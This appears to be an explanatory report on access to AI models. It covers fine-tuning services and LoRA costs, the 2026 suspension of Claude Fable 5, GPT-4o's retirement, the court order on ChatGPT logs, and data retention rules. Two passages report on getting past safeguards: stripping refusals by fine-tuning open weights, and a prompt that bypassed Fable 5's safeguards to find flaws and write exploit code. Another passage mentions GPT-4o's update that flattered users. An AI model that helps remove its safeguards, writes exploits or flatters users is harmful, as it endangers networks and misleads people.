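When instructions aren't enough, a developer can train the model on examples of the answers it should give. Some makers of closed models have sold this as a service. The customer uploads the examples, and the maker trains and runs an adapted version for that customer. The customer needs no chips and little expertise, but never receives the weights.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it notified developers that organisations that had never used the service could no longer start. Active customers can train new versions until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

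Customers already had few models they could fine-tune. A developer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, wrote that they could use only versions of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning, and asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning would be wasted once OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 mini. Customers can keep their examples and use them to train another model, but they have to pay for the training and testing again.

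Other companies have offered similar services for closed models. Amazon introduced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in 2024, and Google has offered it for several Gemini models. These services cover only particular models, and customers can't keep using them if the company ends them.

When Cursor began work on Composer 2.5, it could go back to the Kimi K2.5 weights and train them differently. Moonshot released a newer model, K2.6, in April, but Cursor did not have to switch to it.

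### Small add-on weights

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it without changing most of them. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them.

A model's weights are arranged in tables called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

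adapted matrix = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

parameters to train = r × (d + k)

The developer chooses r, the rank, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so every weight can change. But the changes can't all be independent, because they are calculated from far fewer numbers. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

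A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights. At a rank of 16, LoRA adds 16 × (5,000 + 5,000) = 160,000 trainable parameters to it, or 0.64% of that number. A 27-billion-parameter model made up entirely of such matrices would have 1,080 of them and need about 173 million added parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the added parameters would take up 0.35 GB, compared with 54 GB for the model.

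LoRA also needs much less memory during training. In a common set-up, each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes. Two hold the weight, two hold the gradient (which shows how to change the weight), and 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. Training all 27 billion parameters this way takes 432 GB. With LoRA, the unchanged weights take 54 GB and the add-on about 3 GB, which fits on one 80 GB chip with some room for intermediate results. Storing the unchanged weights in 4 bits each reduces the total to about 16 GB, which can fit on a good gaming card if the training texts are short.

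After training, the developer can merge the add-on into the weights, so that the model runs no slower than before. If the add-on stays separate, a host can load one copy of the model and apply a different customer's add-on to each request, so customers with different fine-tuned versions can share the cost of the chips. Whether those customers can download their add-ons depends on the host.

LoRA usually works well for teaching a model a format, a style or a narrow task. It works less well for adding a lot of new knowledge, because the small add-on limits how much the model can change.

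### Retraining all the weights

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, usually with a fairly small set of examples. Continued training, which Cursor used, puts the model through another long stage of learning.

| Kind of change | Access modes that allow it | What it needs | Who holds the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | All four | Instructions and test cases | The user |
| Maker's fine-tuning service | Closed and hosted, if the maker offers it | Examples and a fee | The maker |
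| Add-on weights (LoRA) | Self-hosting, personal devices for smaller models, and some hosts | Examples and enough memory for the model | The user, or the host if it does not release them |
| Full fine-tuning | Self-hosting and some hosts | Examples and several times the model's memory | The user, or the host if it does not release them |
| Continued training | Self-hosting, including rented clusters | A large data collection, many chips and specialist staff | The user |

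At 16 bytes per parameter, training all of Kimi K2.5 would take 16.6 TB of memory, more than 57 Nvidia B300 chips can hold together. Cursor trained on B300s, using lower-precision numbers for some of the work, and wrote some of its own software for the chips. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the model for Cursor on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes even though Cursor was training all of the model's trillion parameters.

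Cursor also used its access to the weights to make the model faster. It trained extra layers that guess several tokens ahead, for use in speculative decoding. Customers of a closed model can't add layers like these themselves.

A company that holds its own version of a model still depends on the original developer for better base models, and changing to a different base takes work. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could replace most others almost at once (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Cursor's developer told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Unlike most companies that build on Kimi or Qwen, it has an alternative, because SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in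 August and the two had already begun training a much larger model from scratch.

### Changes that remove safeguards

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing requests that its maker trained it to refuse, such as requests for help attacking a computer network. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing this to Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training examples, monitor how customers use the resulting model and shut it down, but a maker can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights.

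The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this risk but also recognises significant research and commercial benefits from open weights, especially for people and organisations with few resources.

Defenders of open weights reply that safety research depends on being able to change models. Researchers can weaken a safeguard on purpose to learn why it fails, or train a model to hide something and test whether anyone can find it. Pesaranghader and Li describe a more everyday use, in which researchers make several altered copies of a model and treat disagreement between the copies' answers as a sign that an answer may be made up. A maker could avoid most of the risk by giving only selected researchers private access to its weights, but it would then decide who may study its model and could turn away its critics.

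Makers can also build in some safeguards before they publish a model. Moonshot, for example, says it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. But someone with enough data and compute might be able to train hacking skills into the model, much as Cursor used its own data to greatly improve Kimi's programming for Composer 2. Few criminals could afford training on that scale, but a government could. Removing hacking data may also make a model less useful to the people who defend networks.

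A third reply is that the capability lag gives defenders time. The committee argues that this no longer holds for hacking. It cites an American developer's finding from September that Zhipu's model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But in July the UK's AI Security Institute had already estimated the lag at four to seven months. The two sides therefore disagree less about the length of the lag than about whether defenders can do enough in that time. Companies often take months to install fixes for known software flaws.

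The lag is also measured between models as their makers published them, and a later user may make them much better at a particular task. Kimi K2.5 alone scores 36.0 on CursorBench, and testing it would not have shown that another company could raise the score to 61.3. A maker that wants to know what its weights could be used for therefore has to train them further itself and test the results before publication, because it can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

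## When a hosted model disappears: Claude in June 2026 and GPT-4o

A developer cannot withdraw weights it has published, but it can switch off a hosted model within hours. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models, which were unavailable for almost three weeks. OpenAI chose to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back after users protested, and removed it again six months later.

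### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations that look for security flaws in order to fix them.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security and ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

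Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 pm, and the next attempt failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The error message included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not cover.

Customers who bought access through another company lost it too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice from Amazon's cloud service, which revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. Vercel, which resells many companies' models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether or when the model would return.

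The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide the next day. The Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These commitments include giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and computing power for testing them.

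Customers got back a somewhat different product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Until July 7, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

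### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a prompt that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's position as described by David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable, and said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also noted that Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking ability. Fable 5 is Mythos with added safeguards, so anyone could gain that ability if the safeguards failed. An unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness",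 according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. The company repeated the Amazon test on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could write the code that exploited one of the flaws.

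If these results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese company that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its claim is specific, and other researchers with the report could check it. The government has published no comparable evidence. Still, a few easy examples can't rule out that a better version of the trick would have produced something more dangerous.

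The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used a type of letter that lets it require an export licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it is unclear whether using Fable 5 from abroad counts as an export, because the customer never receives the model's weights. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring some remote use under export law, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

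Anthropic's competitors kept their models online. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that no other model exceeded the standard set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first. Just Security noted speculation about another motive, because the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since at least February.

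The government soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By October the administration had still not published its framework for such models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. A company planning to build on the next top closed model therefore can't look up the conditions under which the government might delay or restrict that model.

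### What customers used instead

Most customers could keep working because Opus 4.8 was still available. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index that summer, it was at most four points behind Fable 5, while GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, was up to nine points behind. For general work, switching to the older Claude model therefore meant a smaller drop in quality than switching to an open-weight model, and it required little new set-up.

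Fable 5 had also been available for less than four days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. Even in August it accounted for only 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Gizmodo reported. Many customers preferred the cheaper Opus 4.8, so an order against Opus would have done much more damage.

But Opus 4.8 comes from the same company and country as Fable 5, so it is a weak safeguard against a wider order. A company outside the United States that wants protection from the US government needs a model that neither an American maker nor an American host can switch off. *Fable 5 ban* (2026), an article on the technology site The New Stack, recommends open-weight models as a second source, like the alternative suppliers that hardware manufacturers approve in advance. The comparison is good because replacing a model can take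 months, as DoorDash told the House committees.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, quotes several people who drew similar lessons. Nadia Kadhim, who runs a European AI research organisation, warned that hospitals, banks and energy companies could lose services they need without notice or a right to appeal. British MP Alistair Carns said British hospitals had been testing the model when it disappeared.

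There is less evidence that customers changed suppliers. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that shares in Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, rose by more than 30% the following Monday. Zhipu had also just released that model, so the ban explains at most part of the rise. Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order, but they had been popular there long before it. They were also far cheaper than Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the time.

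Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the following quarter, so customers did not leave en masse. The company still told investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, so the change mainly affected people using the ChatGPT website and app. Many complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had received no warning. Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed the model again.

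On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3. In mid-February, OpenAI also removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, after giving developers about three months' notice.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could mean as many as 800,000 people. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who could. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT (an assumed share), about 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

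Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protests against the first removal. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and found that their methods no longer worked as well. Others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from people who were upset enough to write them, so they don't show how common either reaction was among users.

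For these users, a model with higher test scores did not necessarily replace GPT-4o. A company can test whether a new model still fills in forms correctly, but someone who liked GPT-4o's writing style had no equivalent test and could only try to get GPT-5 to imitate it. Some protesters asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, which would have let a host keep offering the model for as long as enough people paid for it.

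OpenAI also had reasons to want GPT-4o out of use. In April 2025 an update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Several families later sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have stopped people from running the flattering version on their own machines.

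### How much notice makers give

The main providers normally tell API customers well in advance when they will retire a model. In early 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon promised to keep most models on its Bedrock service for at least 12 months after launch and to give at least six months' notice before removing them. Google listed retirement dates for its stable Gemini models, usually no earlier than a year after release.

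OpenAI has given different amounts of notice for different products. ChatGPT users got no notice the first time it removed GPT-4o and 15 days the second time, while active customers of its fine-tuning service got eight months. The API's notice periods therefore may not apply to people who rely on a chat app.

Sixty days is enough to change the model's name in a program and run some tests, but it may be too short for a hospital or bank that has to get a new system approved. A notice period is also only a promise by the provider, and it did not protect Fable 5's users from an order that took effect immediately.

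In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users of its chat service after formally retiring the model in January 2026. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but the promise gives customers no right to use one. Serving a model with few users costs far more than storing its weights.

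### Other ways to lose access

Government orders and retirements end access to a particular model. Other failures are more common, but most are shorter or affect only some users.

| Cause | Example | Duration | Would a downloaded copy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5, June 2026 | Almost three weeks | Yes, if the user may still run it |
| Retirement | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Permanent | Yes |
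| Outage | Claude, April 28, 2026 | 78 minutes | Yes, but the user's own machines can fail too |
| Capacity limit | Half of the weekly allowance for Fable 5, July 2026 | One week, then extra charges | Only up to the capacity of the user's machines |
| Price rise | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August 2026 | Still in force | Yes, though hardware and electricity prices can rise too |
| Regional block | OpenAI and Anthropic in China, including Hong Kong | Ongoing | Yes |

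The April outage stopped people from reaching Claude's website and caused errors in the API, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). It also affected the version for government customers. Another fault, on July 7, mainly affected Fable 5. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) shows that engineers were still working on it more than three hours after the first report. July 7 was also the last day that many subscribers' plans included Fable 5.

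Cloud contracts often promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The April outage alone lasted almost twice that long. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted about 5% of a year, roughly 50 times what a 99.9% promise allows. But customers could seldom claim much for either, because providers usually compensate for outages with credit towards future bills, and such contracts usually excuse the provider when a government order is the cause.

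Individual users can also lose their accounts for breaking a provider's rules. A model can also get worse while it is still available, as Claude did in August 2025.

### What a downloaded copy protects against

A user who has downloaded a model can keep running it after its maker retires it, raises its price or goes out of business. Export controls can do little about copies that are already abroad. Tech Policy Press notes that open-weight models have so far avoided such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, adds that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the supply of chips is an obvious chokepoint.

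How much this protects a user depends on where the copy runs.

| Access mode | Who can cut off the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and hosted | The maker, a cloud partner or a government with power over either | Switch to a different model |
| Open-weight on someone else's service | The host or a government with power over it | Move to another host of the same model |
| Open-weight on servers the user controls | The owner of any rented servers, or the user's own government | Move the weights to other servers |
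| Open-weight on a personal device | In practice, hardly anyone | Restore the model from a backup if the device breaks |

Most people who use open-weight models go through a host, which can drop a model whenever it likes. Older models cost more per token to serve as customers leave and batches shrink, so hosts have a good reason to drop them. A popular model such as K3 has many hosts, so its users can move if one drops it. An unpopular model may end up with no host, and its remaining users then need their own hardware to run it.

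An organisation that hosts a model itself also takes on the risk of breakdowns. A server that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. With a second server that fails independently and can take over at once, both are down only 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. But the organisation has to pay for a server it rarely needs, and for K3 even the smallest set-up would add about $210,000 a year in rent. The failures may also not be independent in practice, because a power cut or a faulty software update can easily stop both servers.

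Google, by contrast, shares its spare machines among very many users, so each user pays little for them. Engineers at a large host also watch the system at night. A downloaded model stays unrepaired until someone installs a fix. When Moonshot corrected the chat templates for K2, for example, users with older copies had to find out about the change and download the new files.

The owner of a downloaded model can keep using it for years, but the model will lack information about later events unless the owner supplies it, and newer models will soon be better at most tasks. The maker may not publish the weights of those newer models. Alibaba had published the weights of many Qwen models, but it kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private when it released that model in September 2025. Users of earlier Qwen models could keep them, but they had to go through Alibaba's service to use Qwen3-Max.

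For most businesses, the strongest protection is to use a hosted model for daily work and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve. A company could send a sample of its real requests to both every month and record which ones the reserve model gets wrong. It would still need a way to start running the reserve model quickly if it lost the hosted one, either on its own machines or through a host in another country. A small clinic that uses Claude to summarise letters might manage with Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. A software company whose agents depend on Fable 5 would have to accept worse results, and might need weeks to find enough chips for K3.

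## Who keeps the record: the court order on ChatGPT conversations

A company that hosts a model handles everything its customers type into it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. Those users were not parties to the lawsuit, in which The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright.

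### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT can reproduce its articles word for word. Records of ChatGPT's output are the obvious place to look for examples, and in January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those records. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymize them. OpenAI objected that users had asked for the deletions and that many privacy laws give them that right.

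By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would keep these chats without a court order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, from then until further notice. The order covered even logs that a privacy law required OpenAI to delete.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most use of the API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions that large organisations and universities buy. API customers with a zero-retention agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

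The duty ended on September 26, 2025. In October OpenAI said that it would still store a limited set of data from April to September because the Times wanted it kept, but that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open the stored data. The stored data starts in April, a month before the order, presumably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats deleted in April still existed in mid-May.

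### The demand for 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations. This second dispute affected people who had never deleted anything, because OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search only a few details, such as the date. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that finding every chat that mentions The New York Times would require decompressing all the stored conversations. OpenAI and the publishers therefore agreed to use a sample, but they disagreed about its size. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later asked for 120 million, before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

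OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over the relevant chats, but the publishers wanted all of it. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing details that identified users. Wang cited a music publishers' case in which Anthropic had provided a complete sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had done so voluntarily.

OpenAI's main objection was that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. By the publishers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats (0.001% to 0.006%) might be relevant to their claims. The rest could include love letters, questions about immigration status and people's finances. This is a serious objection, but the publishers also had a good reason to want the full sample, because without it they could not check OpenAI's search or its figures for how rarely ChatGPT copies articles.

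Removing names does not always make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters at The New York Times identified one user from searches for local services and relatives. The ChatGPT sample is better protected because OpenAI did not publish it. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing anything that isn't directly relevant.

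District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI complied. In March Wang ordered it to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, again without identifying details (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog that follows AI copyright cases). According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They may therefore contain more copying than the first sample.

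### Where the case stands

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted what the company had told the court (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search both its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. If OpenAI had these tools, it may have been able to find the relevant chats without exposing so many others.

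OpenAI has since used the logs in its defence. In a brief filed on October 23, it said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. It added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). The full brief is under seal, so outsiders can't check how the expert counted.

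At the start of November, the two sides were waiting for a summary judgment, which can settle some questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers' motion covers only training, so a ruling on it may not settle whether ChatGPT's answers also infringe copyright.

### What a hosted prompt leaves behind

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the host, so an internet provider can see that someone is using ChatGPT but not what they are typing. The host has to decrypt the prompt because its chips need the text to calculate an answer. Some hosts save the key-value cache, which contains information derived from the text, for later requests.

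Hosts usually check prompts and answers for misuse, and people may read those that automated systems flag. Hosts also store conversations so users can return to them, and may keep separate logs to investigate faults. Consumer conversations may become training data unless the user opts out. Deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

People may also read chats to improve the product. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes outside workers whom OpenAI pays to do this. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that some of the chats contain personal information. Two users then sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

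OpenAI may answer such claims as it did in another privacy case. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), it argued that the user had accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties. That argument may work in a US court, but few users read the terms, and European law requires more. Constantin notes that the EU's top court has placed the duty to inform users on the company that collects the data.

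A stored conversation can also leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Once a host deletes a conversation, it can no longer leak it or hand it over. Discussing OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much in the first place.

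### How long OpenAI keeps conversations

These are the terms that OpenAI published with its statement on the order.

| Account | How long OpenAI keeps conversations | Used for training? | Covered by the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Unless the user opts out | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Not by default | Yes |
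| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the organisation decides, then up to 30 days after deletion | Not by default | No |
| API | 30 days in logs, and longer for some features | Not by default | Yes |
| API with zero retention | Not at all | Not by default | No |

In every row except the last, OpenAI may keep data longer if the law requires it. The May 2025 order required this for everyone it covered, and no setting in a consumer account could prevent it. A zero-retention agreement gives much stronger protection against such an order, but only some business customers can get one, and they have to trust that the host stores nothing.

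### Claude Fable's 30 days

Anthropic offered zero retention to some businesses too, but withdrew it for its strongest models. From June 2026, anyone using Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days for safety monitoring. A single request may look harmless even if it is one step in an attack on a computer network, so a host that deletes each conversation immediately can miss the attack.

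Thirty days is no longer than OpenAI normally keeps API logs. But Anthropic told organisations with zero-retention agreements that they must accept the new rule to use Fable or stay with older Claude models. For a bank or hospital, that could mean giving up the best model. Anthropic says it records every time its staff open the data, in a log they can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

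Customers couldn't avoid the rule by using the models through another company. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its policies for these models apply on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* explains that neither Cursor's privacy mode nor a customer's own Anthropic account removed the requirement.

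Anthropic began to relax the rule in September after businesses objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a new programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is meant to give customers the privacy of zero retention. Companies in the programme keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers, presumably to keep them available for safety checks. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an organisation can use Fable 5.1 without 30-day retention only if Anthropic has expressly authorised it.

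The rule may have reduced Anthropic's sales. The company's prospectus discusses Fable's retention problem, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that problem among several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. The other reasons include dissatisfaction with some Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the retention problem.

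### Who holds the record in the other modes

| Access mode | Whose terms apply | Whom a court would ask for the record |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and hosted | The maker's, and those of any cloud partner in between | The maker or the cloud partner |
| Open-weight on someone else's service | The host's | The host |
| Open-weight on servers the user controls | The organisation's own, and those of any company that rents it the servers | The organisation |
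| Open-weight on a personal device | The user decides | The user |

When someone uses an open-weight model through an independent host, the model's maker normally doesn't receive the conversation. DeepSeek's own service stores conversations in China, but an American company that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers doesn't need to send them there. Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data, but Italians could still use the same weights elsewhere. The host may keep more than the maker would, though, so customers have to read its terms. A service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to other hosts, adds another company that may keep a copy.

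An organisation that self-hosts a model decides what to log and how long to keep the logs. Its staff may gain little privacy, because their employer can now read their prompts. Privacy laws still apply to any personal data in the logs, and the organisation has to protect the logs from intruders.

A model on a laptop can run offline, and the laptop's owner can delete a conversation at once. But a court can order the owner to hand over saved chats, and deleting them after a lawsuit has begun can lead to penalties. The owner learns of the demand and can object, whereas ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI to object for them. Most of those users will never know whether their chats were in the sample.

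Even when the model runs locally, the software around it may send data elsewhere. If the software searches the web, the search company receives the query. An agent connected to an email account or online calendar sends requests to those services, and an automatic backup may copy the whole chat history to someone else's cloud. Someone who wants to be sure nothing leaves the laptop has to turn these features off or disconnect the laptop from the internet.

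### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Few people can run a large model at home, so some companies have built cloud services designed to keep even the company from reading users' data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too hard for the model on an iPhone. Meta and Google announced similar systems in 2025.

Apple's system relies on chips that can issue a signed record of the software they have loaded. Before the phone sends a request, each server that might handle it provides such a record. The phone compares the software's fingerprint with a public list of releases. Apple can add entries to this list but can't remove any unnoticed. The phone won't use a server whose software isn't on the list, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. The request then goes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet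 address from Apple.

The server decrypts the request, calculates the answer and erases both. Its software has no remote login that staff could use to read conversations, and it can write only certain kinds of log entries. Each restart destroys the keys to the server's storage, so any data left there becomes unreadable.

The check proves that a server with a genuine Apple key reported running a published version of the software. Outside researchers can download that software and run it on a Mac to see whether it does what Apple claims, and Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. ChatGPT's users can find out far less about OpenAI's servers.

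Users still have to trust Apple in several ways. It designs the chips that sign the records and writes the iPhone software that checks them. Researchers have the source code for only some parts of the system, so they must work out the rest from the finished programs and could miss a flaw. Someone with physical access might also tamper with a server, though Apple has an outside observer watch some of its hardware checks. In October 2025, researchers broke protections comparable to Apple's on Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000, but they did not test Apple's chips.

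If Apple received an order like the one against OpenAI, it could not hand over conversations that its servers had already erased, but the court might order it to install software that saves new ones. Phones would accept that software once Apple had added it to the public list. Researchers could then discover the change, so it would be hard to keep secret.

Apple gives up some oversight in return for this privacy. It can't search old conversations for signs of an attack, as Anthropic wants to do with Fable. It would also have trouble investigating complaints about bad answers, since even Anthropic's looser privacy rules slowed its search for Claude's faults in 2025.

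## What users agree to: the Kimi K3 licence and hosted terms of service

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 accepts a licence of about one page, which mainly sets conditions for companies that make money from the model. Claude users accept Anthropic's terms of service and a 17-page usage policy. These documents also regulate what each person does with Claude.

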